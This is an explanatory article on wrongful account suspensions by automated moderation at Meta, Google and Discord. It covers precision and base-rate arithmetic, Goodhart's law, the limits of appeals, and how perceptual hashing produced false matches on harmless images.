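# Wrongful account suspensions by automated systems, the limits of appeals, and the comparison with Goodhart's law

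## How accounts are flagged, suspended and reviewed

Online platforms, AI companies and gig-work apps use automated systems to find and suspend accounts that break their rules. A suspension here is any loss of access to an account, temporary or permanent. Some people are suspended despite having done nothing wrong. On 28 November 2026, for example, Google suspended software engineer Noah Dunnagan's account on suspicion that a bot had created it, as El Khyat (2026) reported in *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out*. After Dunnagan complained on X, senior staff at Google noticed the mistake and restored his account, according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*.

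Most people who lose an account can't count on senior staff noticing, so they depend on the platform's ordinary process, which this section describes.

### From signal to appeal

*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, splits moderation into six phases: defining the rules, detecting possible violations, evaluating them, enforcing penalties, hearing appeals and educating users. Detection starts from a signal, which is anything a system can read off an account, such as a photo, a phrase or a login from an unfamiliar place. A model turns the signals into a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the account or upload is to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises a flag. A flag is only an automated sign that something may be wrong, and it may not lead to a penalty.

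Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses one model to predict whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system to act on that prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to human reviewers. When a model is new and its predictions are unreliable, reviewers can make the final decision, and the model learns from their decisions. As the model improves, the software can act without reviewers more often. Facebook (2020) announced that its systems would check more content before people did, across all types of violation, and would automatically remove content that was extremely likely to break the rules. By 2023 the company was removing millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

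Human review, in which a person examines a flag or an appeal and can change the outcome, can therefore happen before the penalty, after it or not at all. Kamara and colleagues point out that when a filter blocks material at upload, detection, evaluation and enforcement may happen in a single step. In that case, an appeal is the first opportunity for human review.

The size of the penalty depends on the rule. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, described two tracks in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). For most violations, Meta records strikes and increases the penalty as they accumulate. For the most serious, which the Board describes as "one and done", a user loses the account after a single violation. Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives posting child sexual exploitation content as an example. The severity suits the offence, but a user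 can also lose twenty years of photos and contacts without warning because of one wrong score.

After Meta disables an account, the user sees a message at the next login, and Meta also tells the user whether a further review is available. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, largely from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Under the Board's principles, platforms should state the rule, the penalty, the ways to appeal and the part that automation played.

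According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But many of the Board's commenters thought that software alone had decided, even on appeal, and some complained of refusals within moments. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Canadian Press and CBC News, gives the example of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. Minutes after she appealed, Meta told her that the case was closed, and it never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. Such a fast refusal doesn't prove that no person reviewed the appeal, and nobody has established that Meta was wrong about Ault. The Board called the comments anecdotal, but it also laid down the general principle that an appeal is not effective if it runs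 the same decision through the same automated process.

### Three kinds of signal

How a flag goes wrong, and what a reviewer would have to check to find out, depends on what the system measured.

Matching is the simplest method. The platform keeps a list of material that it knows breaks the rules, and software compares each upload with the list, often using a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar images get similar codes. Meta describes its technology as very good at catching the same content millions of times. The technology also acts on close copies, and this can cause mistakes. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a third image in which two small word changes have made the headline accurate. People can see fairly easily that the third image is harmless, but software struggles to do so. A mistake in the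 list would be worse, since a single bad entry would flag everybody who uploads that image.

Classifiers deal with material that isn't on any list. A classifier is a model trained on many earlier human decisions to predict how a reviewer would label something new. It flags material only because it resembles past violations, and the information that would clear the user is often not in the picture or sentence itself. Facebook's 2020 announcement used bullying as its example, since whether someone is being bullied can depend on nuance and context that the post doesn't contain.

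Behavioural signs concern what an account does, regardless of the content it posts. They include login times and locations, devices, posting frequency and links to other accounts. Kamara and colleagues list account information, IP addresses and posting frequency among them, and note that efforts to find coordinated networks of deceptive accounts have relied mainly on such data. Facebook (2019) described judging whether an account was probably fake from signals about how someone had created it and was using it. Meta may also disable an account because its owner liked or saved violating content, or belonged to a group that Meta removed for a severe violation.

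A behavioural signal can be accurate even when the user is innocent. Some of the Board's commenters said that Meta disabled their accounts after strangers had broken into them and used them. Others had opened a new account after a ban and lost that one too, for evading the ban. If the first ban was a mistake, so was the second, but a reviewer who checks only whether the new account belongs to a banned user will find that it does. To catch these mistakes, reviewers need evidence about who was using the account or whether the first ban was justified.

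### Base rates, precision and the threshold

A false positive is a flag or suspension that falls on someone who did not break the rule. Even a system that flags only a tiny share of innocent users can be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. This can happen when the base rate, the share of all accounts that break the rule, is very low, because the false positives can then outnumber the correct flags.

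The number that matters to somebody facing a suspension is precision, the share of flagged or suspended accounts that really broke the rule. Bayes' rule gives it. In words, precision is the number of offenders flagged divided by the number of accounts flagged, guilty and innocent together. In symbols, let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of offenders that the system flags, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Then

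precision = P(offender | flag) = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A hypothetical platform has one billion accounts, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100,000, break a rule. Its detection system catches 90% of these offenders and flags only 0.1% of innocent accounts, which is good by most standards. But because there are so many innocent accounts, the system produces about one million wrong flags and 90,000 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%.

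Now suppose the platform raises the score threshold, and the system flags 70% of offenders and 1 in 100,000 innocent accounts.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Offenders missed | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 87.5% |

Before any flag, the odds that a given account belongs to an offender are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag an offender than an innocent person. For a flag to be right even half the time, this ratio would have to be about 10,000. At the lower threshold it is 900, which raises the odds to only about 1 to 11. At the higher threshold it is 70,000, which raises them to 7 to 1.

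The change spared about 990,000 innocent accounts and let 20,000 more offenders through, or about fifty innocent accounts spared for each extra offender missed. That trade-off seems clearly worthwhile if the offenders send spam, but not if they are grooming children. In that case, the platform might reasonably keep the lower threshold and pay people to check the flags before anyone loses an account.

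The two errors also harm different people, and the platform, which chooses the threshold, bears only part of the harm from either. False positives harm users like those who submitted comments to the Board, who described damage to their friendships, mental health and income. Missed violations harm the people the offender is targeting. In the Board's case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta disabled the account only after the journalist had complained to employees she happened to know.

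Human review helps, but less than one might hope. If reviewers examined all 1.09 million flags at the lower threshold and judged both guilty and innocent accounts correctly 95% of the time, they would uphold 85,500 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones, for a precision of about 63%. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's. If they see the same photo with the same missing context, they may well misjudge the same accounts. When an appeal runs the same model on the same inputs, *t*/*f* for the second review is effectively 1 and precision doesn't change, which is the arithmetic behind the Board's principle on appeals.

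Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the detector. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the last quarter of 2025. At that base rate, the hypothetical detector would have a precision of about 98% at its lower threshold. A company could therefore get very high precision against fake accounts but very low precision when it uses an equally good detector to look for a rare crime.

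People often confuse these quantities in public arguments about detection tools. EDRi (2024), a network of European digital rights groups, disputed a European Commission report that put false positives at only 0.1% for scanning tools from Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit. Citing the journalist Alexander Fanta, EDRi answered that the tool misses one in five pieces of abuse material at this setting. That is a fair point about the threshold, but EDRi also equates 0.1% false positives with 99.9% precision, which is correct only if the 0.1% is a share of flags. If it is a share of innocent images, precision could be almost anything; in the invented example, precision was 8% with the same 0.1%.

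Meta's published precision figures cover removed content, not suspended accounts. Meta's *Precision* explains that people re-examine a sample of the items the company acted on and label each as violating or not. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) instead counted wrongful removals as a share of everything people posted, and put them at less than 0.1%. The two figures are compatible. Meta removed less than 1% of all content that quarter, and if about a tenth of those removals were mistakes, they made up less than about 0.1% of all content. The second figure sounds far better because its denominator includes hundreds of billions of posts that Meta took no action on.

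Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that by Meta's own count it wrongly took action on more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges that this count rises whenever enforcement expands, even if precision stays the same. Wrongly deleting an account also does much more harm than wrongly deleting a post, but the Board is still asking platforms to report basic totals for accounts, such as how many they disabled and under which rule.

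Meta has also tried raising the threshold. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing content (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had halved, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* highlighted the areas that got worse and a fall in spam removals from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. The direction of these changes matches the worked example. It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed, because Meta also stopped scanning for less serious violations at the same time and relied on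 users to report them.

### Goodhart's law, and the flag as a proxy

Central banks ran into a related difficulty in the early 1970s, when they wanted to control inflation but had no direct way to do it. They set targets for the money supply instead, and each bank tended to pick whichever measure of money had until then tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that this accorded with "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the episode, he calls it a throwaway line based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

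The best-known version came later, in 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about audits of British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is much broader than Goodhart's, which was about a statistical relationship. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a relationship can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. The popular version suggests people gaming a number, which is closer to the work of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have had the idea first, according to Manheim (2023) in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Manheim suggests secrecy as one defence against gaming, but concedes that it raises obvious problems of fairness and transparency. Platforms have the same reason to keep their signals secret, which may partly explain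 why suspension notices contain so little information.

A flag is a measurable proxy for whether the person broke the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general structure. A regulator has a true goal *G* but knows too little to act on it directly, so it acts on a measure *M* and permits only cases in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. For suspensions, the direction is reversed. *G* is whether the user kept to the rules, *M* is the score, and the account stays active as long as *M* is below *c*. Software can't observe *G* directly, so it relies on signals such as a matching hash, a resemblance to old violations or an odd pattern of logins. These accompanied rule-breaking in past cases but can also occur without it. *M* and *G* can diverge in several ways, some of which don't involve anyone gaming the system. Even Meta's precision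 figure compares the company's removals with *G* only indirectly, through the labels that reviewers give to a sample, and Meta acknowledges that reviewers sometimes get those labels wrong.

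## Google: medical photographs and a developer's locked account

In February 2021, two fathers in different US states lost their Google accounts over photographs they had taken for their children's doctors. A classifier flagged the photographs, and Google's human reviewers, whose job includes catching its mistakes, upheld the flags. Kashmir Hill reported both cases in the New York Times article *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), using only the men's first names, Mark and Cassio.

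### The two fathers

Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, noticed on a Friday night that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. He took photos with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife arranged an emergency video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for pictures in advance. She texted a few close-ups from Mark's phone to her iPhone, then uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. Mark's phone automatically backed up his photos to Google's cloud.

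Google told Hill that it scans only after an "affirmative action" by the user, and that an automatic backup counts as one. This is a broad definition of "affirmative". Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* points out that people expect smartphones to make such uploads, and that they agree to the scanning only in a technical sense.

The photos were new, so they couldn't have matched any list of known abuse images. Google had built a classifier in 2018 to find unlisted abuse images, and it flagged them. According to Hill, a human moderator would then have checked that they met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. When a moderator confirms such material, Google locks the account, searches it for more and, as federal law requires, reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for these reports.

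Two days after taking the photos, Mark got a notification that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. A link led to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse. He guessed what had happened and explained his son's infection in a form requesting a review. A few days later Google refused, with no further explanation.

Within a week of the photos, a police investigator in San Francisco had already asked for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history and messages. Mark found out in December, when a letter arrived with copies of the search warrants. The investigator had tried to contact him, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. The investigator had since closed the case, writing in his report that "no crime occurred". Mark appealed to Google again and attached the police report, but Google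 still refused to restore his account.

Cassio's trouble in Houston began a day after Mark's. A pediatrician had asked Cassio for pictures of his son's infection. His Android phone had backed them up to Google Photos, and he had sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Houston police called him in later that year and cleared him quickly once he showed a detective his messages with the pediatrician. He didn't get his account back either, although he was a paying customer.

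EFF, a US digital civil liberties group, noted that two such mistakes within a day could be a coincidence or point to a flaw in the software or the review process at that time. Nobody outside Google can tell which. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill later said neither father had recovered his account, though one had retrieved some of the data Google had turned over to the police.

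NCMEC reported that its tip line alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. Hill found that this total included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

### Why human review did not help

Hill saw Mark's photos and thought the decision to flag them was understandable, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. But Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about child pornography crimes, told her that medical images don't meet the legal definition, because their purpose isn't sexual. Legality therefore depended on why Mark took the photos, which a close-up doesn't show. The evidence of his purpose was the nurse's request, the appointment and the upload to the provider.

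A reviewer who sees only the flagged image has almost the same information as the classifier, so they will tend to misjudge the same pictures. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should question it, may have made this worse. But a careful reviewer who didn't know about the classifier might have judged Mark's photos the same way.

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told Hill that the company had consulted pediatricians so that its reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical photos. She said reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photos. That preparation helps only if the illness is visible. Mark had noticed pain, which photos don't record, and swelling, which a stranger might easily miss.

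The missing context explains the first decision better than the refused appeals, because Mark told Google about the infection in his first appeal and had a police report by his second. In standing by its decision, Google also cited a video found in its search of the account, six months older than the photos, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and couldn't look for it without access to his account. He thought it probably showed a morning when he, his wife and their son woke up together. If the video counted against him on appeal, he was contesting a decision that rested partly on evidence he couldn't examine.

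In 2022, a customer support representative gave Cassio yet another explanation, that sending the pictures to his wife had violated the chat service's terms. That suggests a rule about the image itself, whatever the sender's purpose. Such a rule has some merit. Dave Willner, who has worked in trust and safety at several large technology companies, made the case for it in a later New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, saying that people who seek out pictures of naked children also collect and share ones that parents took innocently. A platform that accepted every innocent explanation would also be easy to fool, since guilty users could give the same explanation.

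Still, this doesn't justify the decisions about the fathers. Google's reviewers were supposed to apply the legal definition, and neither Hessick nor the San Francisco investigator thought that Mark's photos met it. Google also had a police report clearing Mark, which a guilty user couldn't easily have produced.

### What the police findings show about the flags

Police often decide not to pursue a report that began with a platform's flag. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, which receives NCMEC's reports about users in Germany, judged that roughly half of those it received in 2024 were not criminally relevant under German law. This figure doesn't show that half of the flags were false positives.

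A platform's rule can be broader than the criminal law. An image may be lawful in the country where the user lives and still violate Google's policies. The law may also consider the user's age or intent where the platform's rule does not. In these cases, police can be right to drop a report even though the image was correctly flagged under the platform's rule. A flag can also be wrong even though police first assessed the report as relevant, because they may clear the person once they investigate.

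According to EFF, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to authorities in the EU in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known abuse material. Manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of these cases. That share, about 41%, roughly measures the precision of matching, and it is low for what is supposed to be the reliable method.

EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported, in which 75% of the users had sent images for "non-malicious" reasons such as outrage or poor humour. According to the NZ Herald article, they included teenagers in a relationship who had shared intimate images of themselves, and people who had passed on a crude meme because they found it funny. EFF presents both findings as evidence that the scans are inaccurate, but the Facebook finding doesn't show that, because the software may have correctly identified what was in the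 pictures even though it couldn't identify why people had sent them. Both figures come from company reviews, so they don't show what police would have decided.

The fathers' cases are stronger evidence of error than most dropped reports because the police knew more about the purpose of the photos than a reviewer who had only the images. The San Francisco investigator had the contents of Mark's account and found that the incident didn't have the elements of a crime, not just that there was too little evidence to prosecute. The Houston detective saw the conversation with the pediatrician.

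We can't tell from two cases how often this happens. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022), by Google's head of trust and safety operations, describes the company's false positive rate as "incredibly low" but gives no number. It attributes the low rate to the use of confirmed material to find identical or similar images. Around 90% of the imagery that Google reports matches previously identified material, so an average over all reports mostly reflects matching. If every match were right and one in twenty of the newly discovered images were harmless, only 0.5% of the total would be wrong, but a parent with a new photograph could learn very little from that figure.

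Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over this material in the first half of 2022, according to Jasper. If only one suspension in a thousand was wrong, 270 people lost their accounts by mistake.

The classifier can still be useful. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about abuse images taken in a classroom, some of them previously unknown to the company, which led police to two children who needed protection. Matching against known images can't find a child whose pictures nobody has seen before. That is a reason to flag and check new images, but it doesn't settle what Google should do with an account when better evidence arrives later.

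### What Google changed in its appeals

Two months after Hill's first article, Jasper promised to give users more detailed reasons for suspensions and to let them submit more context on appeal, including documents from independent professionals or law enforcement, the kinds of evidence the fathers had. Jasper also wrote that a member of the child safety team reviews each appeal.

Hill soon followed up with the case of a mother in Colorado, which Michael Tsai's blog excerpts under the title *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). Google refused the woman's appeal in August 2022, and it took her weeks to learn the cause. Her nine-year-old son had used one of her old phones to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months for her account. Google reinstated it after the newspaper asked about it, but didn't tell her.

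A 2023 case better illustrates the revised process. Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in New South Wales, Australia, let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet logged in to her Google account. One of them filmed his bottom on a classmate's dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. Software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the flag, and Google reported it to NCMEC and locked Watkins out of her entire account.

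This time Google gave the reason, child exploitation, and Watkins could answer it. In her appeal she wrote that her sons thought "butts are funny" and had uploaded the video themselves. She also had a paid account and could exchange messages with customer service, but agents told her that the video violated the company's policies even if a child had posted it without understanding. After more than a month she contacted The New York Times. Google restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it and acknowledged that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

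Whether Watkins's suspension was a false positive depends on how one reads the rule. Google continued to call the video a violation, and the video did come from her account. But nobody seems to have disputed her explanation, which Google had from the start. The agents treated her sons' motives as irrelevant, but Google later cited those motives when it restored the account. A more detailed notice could not help her as long as the people deciding her appeal gave no weight to her explanation.

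For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals, according to its page *Your account is disabled*. Users can add information to the second. A parent in Mark's position could therefore use up both appeals before learning that the police had found no crime. Mark didn't learn that he had been investigated and cleared until about ten months after the suspension. Users can sometimes download their data from a disabled account, but Google may refuse this in cases that involve child sexual abuse, account hijacking or terrorist content.

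### The developer's account

Noah Dunnagan, the software engineer who lost his account in November 2026, had a much easier time. His case involved no photograph, and the dispute ended within a day.

Dunnagan was trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, with a secondary account he had created a few years earlier. The app required an identity check before he could use its models, and he said the ban came while he was trying to complete it, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026). *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice told him someone, possibly a bot, appeared to have created or used the account along with several others to violate Google's policies.

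He posted a screenshot on X on 28 November, and millions of people saw it. Many developers took it as proof that they could lose their email for using a Google AI product. One wrote that he was now terrified of using his Gemini subscription, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied that he would fix the problem. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that it had nothing to do with AI usage. Its automated systems look for signs of hijacking or abuse, and in this case they had produced a false positive. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also attributed the lockout to automated security signals, in a reply quoted in IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

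Google didn't name the signals. Dunnagan's explanation was that he had activated a free trial after the account had been inactive for a long time. This is plausible, because a dormant account that is suddenly used to claim something of value could belong to a thief or someone who keeps a stock of fake accounts, though it could also belong to an ordinary user trying out a new app. If Dunnagan is right, the software recorded his behaviour accurately but wrongly treated it as a sign of abuse.

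The notice gave Google's conclusion but not the behaviour it was based on. To appeal, he would have had to show that he wasn't a bot and hadn't misused other accounts, which is hard without knowing why Google thought otherwise. Watkins at least knew what she was accused of and could work out which video had led to the accusation.

As a remedy, Google began rolling out much wider use of SMS verification in such cases on 1 December, so that users can unlock their accounts without waiting for a reviewer. This is a sensible response to a behavioural flag because it provides new evidence. If the software flags a possible takeover by a stranger, a code sent to the owner's phone helps to show who is using the account. The test is weaker against bots, whose operators can also obtain phone numbers, but it makes each fake account more expensive.

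A verification code would not have helped the fathers, because Google's doubts were about the meaning of a photograph. Google never doubted that Mark was the person using his account.

As Sharma points out, Dunnagan had a viral post and the attention of someone at Google DeepMind. Publicity had also worked for Watkins and the mother in Colorado, and some Meta users got their accounts back the same way. But it doesn't always work. Hill wrote about Mark and Cassio in one of the world's most widely read newspapers, and Google told her it stood by its decisions.

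### One account, many services

Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including the record of his son's first years. His mobile phone plan was with Google Fi, so he also lost his phone number. Other companies sent security codes to that number or to his Gmail address, so he couldn't sign in to his accounts with them either. The SMS remedy would fail in a case like his, because a code won't arrive if the suspension also shuts off the user's phone plan.

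Cassio was buying a house, and his request to change his email address made his mortgage broker suspicious until his estate agent vouched for him. Watkins couldn't see messages about her work schedule, check her bank statements, or order from McDonald's, because she signed in to its app with her Google account.

Ed Andersen, another developer, made a narrower complaint that spread alongside Dunnagan's. He wrote that he had tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone and that Google had frozen his Payments account. The freeze stopped his AdSense advertising income, which led YouTube to suspend his channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen didn't say he had lost his email or the rest of his Google account. Elon Musk nevertheless described the problem as people being unable to buy food because Google had suspended their accounts, and by then readers had largely merged the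 two stories.

The difference matters because Andersen argued that Google should block only the service where the problem arose. Google says it already does this for people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, after first warning them. A suspected hijacking justifies locking the whole account until the owner can prove who they are, because a thief with the password can reach everything in it. It is much less clear why a woman should lose her work email for over a month because of a family video on YouTube, when Google could have removed the video and suspended her ability to upload.

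Willner thought Watkins's experience was a good argument against relying on one company for so many services. Watkins concluded that parents should give their children a separate account, which Google also recommends. After Dunnagan's suspension, some developers advised each other to open a spare Google account before trying new Gemini models. Google permits multiple accounts, but that advice carries some risk, because Dunnagan's was also a spare account, which he had left unused for a long time before trying a new Google AI product with it.

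## Discord: harmless images and a ban that review could not lift

In 2026, Discord's software wrongly matched users' images to known harmful material. Discord is a messaging platform that began with video game players and now has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. Unlike Google's reviewers, who misjudged the fathers' photographs, Discord's reviewers made the right decision about thousands of harmless images, by the company's account, but the users stayed banned anyway.

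### How a perceptual hash works

The simplest way to recognise a listed file is to compute an exact fingerprint of its data, but changing a single bit of the file defeats this. A perceptual hash still works after small changes because it keeps only the coarse features of an image.

Suppose the software shrinks a listed image to two rows of four grey squares, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The top row is 200, 180, 60, 40 and the bottom row is 190, 90, 50, 150, so the median brightness is 120. The software writes 1 for each square brighter than the median and 0 for each darker one, which gives the code 1100 1001. It computes a code for every upload in the same way and counts the positions where that code differs from the listed image's code. This count is called the Hamming distance. If it is at or below a threshold, the software flags the upload.

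If someone then adds a dark logo in the bottom right corner, the brightness of the last square drops from 150 to 70. The median falls to 80, so the square with brightness 90 now counts as bright. The new code is 1100 1100 and differs from the original in two places.

| Upload | Code | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Resaved copy | 1100 1001 | 0 |
| Copy with a dark logo | 1100 1100 | 2 |
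| Heavily cropped copy | 1001 1010 | 4 |
| Unrelated photo of bright sky over dark ground | 1111 0000 | 4 |

A threshold of 2 catches the copy with the logo but misses the cropped one. Raising it to 4 catches the cropped copy but also flags the landscape, and no threshold can separate those two because both are the same distance from the listed code. Codes this short are also often close to one another. Of the 70 possible codes with four 1s, 17 are within 2 of the listed code and 53 are within 4.

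Real hashes are longer. *MONET* (2026), a paper about building a large image dataset, describes a common one called pHash. It converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it into wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and gives each a 1 or a 0 depending on whether its strength is above the median.

PhotoDNA, the Microsoft tool that most platforms use to find known child sexual abuse material, works somewhat differently. Microsoft hasn't fully disclosed the method, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from the available information. The tool apparently shrinks the image to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks and measures how brightness changes in four directions within each. Software can then compare two images by the distance between their lists of 144 numbers.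 Steinebach knows of no official threshold for a match.

### Why unrelated images match

With a long code, two unrelated images almost never match by chance. In PDQ, Facebook's 256-bit successor to pHash, the codes of two random images should differ in about 128 bits, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) treats a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports 50 million comparisons between Flickr photos, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. A chance match would therefore have to fall about twelve standard deviations below the average.

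Such a strict threshold misses many altered copies. When McKeown and Buchanan trimmed 5% from each side of their photos, the PDQ codes changed by 83 bits on average. A threshold of about that size would catch roughly half of the trimmed copies. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested one, and it flagged 1% of harmless images, or 10,000 in every million. The paper used this threshold to illustrate the trade-off, and a platform could choose a much stricter one.

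The length of the list matters too, since every entry is another chance for a false match. Steinebach mentions a claim by NCMEC that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is below one in a trillion, which he thinks may be unrealistically low. NCMEC's database held more than 6.3 million hashes, according to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). If the rate were exactly one in a trillion for each comparison with a single hash, a harmless image would have about a 1 in 160,000 chance of matching something in the database. A platform that scanned a billion harmless images would get about 6,300 false matches.

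This arithmetic assumes that the images have nothing in common, but many harmless images share a layout. *MONET* found unrelated images whose pHash codes differed by only 1 bit. Some showed horizontal stripes, and others showed a small object, such as a bee or a coffee mug, on a plain background. Some real copies that differed slightly in colour or resolution were 4 bits apart. Tightening the threshold would therefore miss some real copies before it eliminated these false matches.

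Grids could cause errors in two ways. If the software in the invented example shrank a chessboard to eight grey squares, each would average four light and four dark chess squares into the same grey, so tiny differences in alignment or compression would decide the code. Screenshots of spreadsheets or game inventories also share a frame, whatever their contents. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to unrelated photos, the average share of pHash bits that differed fell from 49% to 43%. They also cite earlier work that found pHash weak on patterned images.

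Image-matching methods have different weaknesses. Steinebach computed PhotoDNA hashes for nine very simple test images and found that some different images had identical hashes, but adding lines made the hashes more distinctive. *MONET* also tested a learned model, which compares images using features learned in training. The model gave two unrelated bar charts made from the same template a similarity of 0.92, far above the 0.75 threshold for removing duplicates from the dataset, even though their pHash codes were 20 bits apart. Spreadsheets and *Minecraft* inventories also follow templates, so a learned model might well confuse them.

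Even so, the similarity between two chessboards' codes can lead to a ban only if the list also contains an image that the software processes as a grid. That image could be a sheet of small abuse images arranged in rows, or a mistaken entry.

### What Discord has disclosed

In its 2023 post, Discord said it scans images with PhotoDNA and other hashing algorithms. It also described a machine-learning model that can measure how similar two images are and help find abuse images that aren't on any list. John Redgrave, then Discord's head of trust and safety, told Albergotti (2023) in *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier* that this meant looking for "visual similarity" to listed material. In a letter to US senators, Discord (2024) identified the technology as a specialised version of CLIP, a model for recognising what images show.

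Discord gave much less detail after the wrongful bans. In a July 2026 thread on X, it said only that its systems match content "against known harmful material" and that "similarity matching can produce false positives". That description could fit PhotoDNA, another hash or the model based on CLIP. Discord hasn't said which one failed, what threshold it used or which listed images the uploads resembled.

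Users speculated about what Discord had left unexplained. In *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a post on the forum Tildes, donn blamed a "neural hash collision" but also guessed that Discord was using PhotoDNA, which isn't a neural network. In *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封*, 楊 (2026) reported speculation by others that abusers had used grids to hide illegal images and that this had made the software sensitive to grids. That is possible, but Discord hasn't confirmed it. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) noticed that the company seemed to avoid calling the system "AI", although most of the angry users did.

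The thread also didn't specify the kind of harmful material. The claim that the software mistook grids for child sexual abuse material comes from users, including one known as Tall Cow, who said he was permanently banned for such material after posting a *Minecraft* screenshot.

People on a gaming platform must post chessboards and inventories all the time, yet the reports of bans over grids came in a burst around the start of July. The timing is a small clue that something had recently changed, perhaps an entry on the list or a threshold.

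### Cleared by staff, still banned

According to Discord's thread, the software is supposed to pause a user's uploads temporarily when it finds a match, and a member of the Trust & Safety team then reviews the image. If the image is harmless, the user can upload again.

A bug banned the accounts. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the users, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans automatically. About 8,200 accounts lost access this way between May and the start of July, and about 200 more over the weekend of 4 and 5 July.

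Images of grids explain about 2% of Discord's known mistaken bans, though many reports blamed them for all of the more than 8,000. In an apology quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed only the weekend's 200 or so bans to "grid-like images" and the rest to "other benign images".

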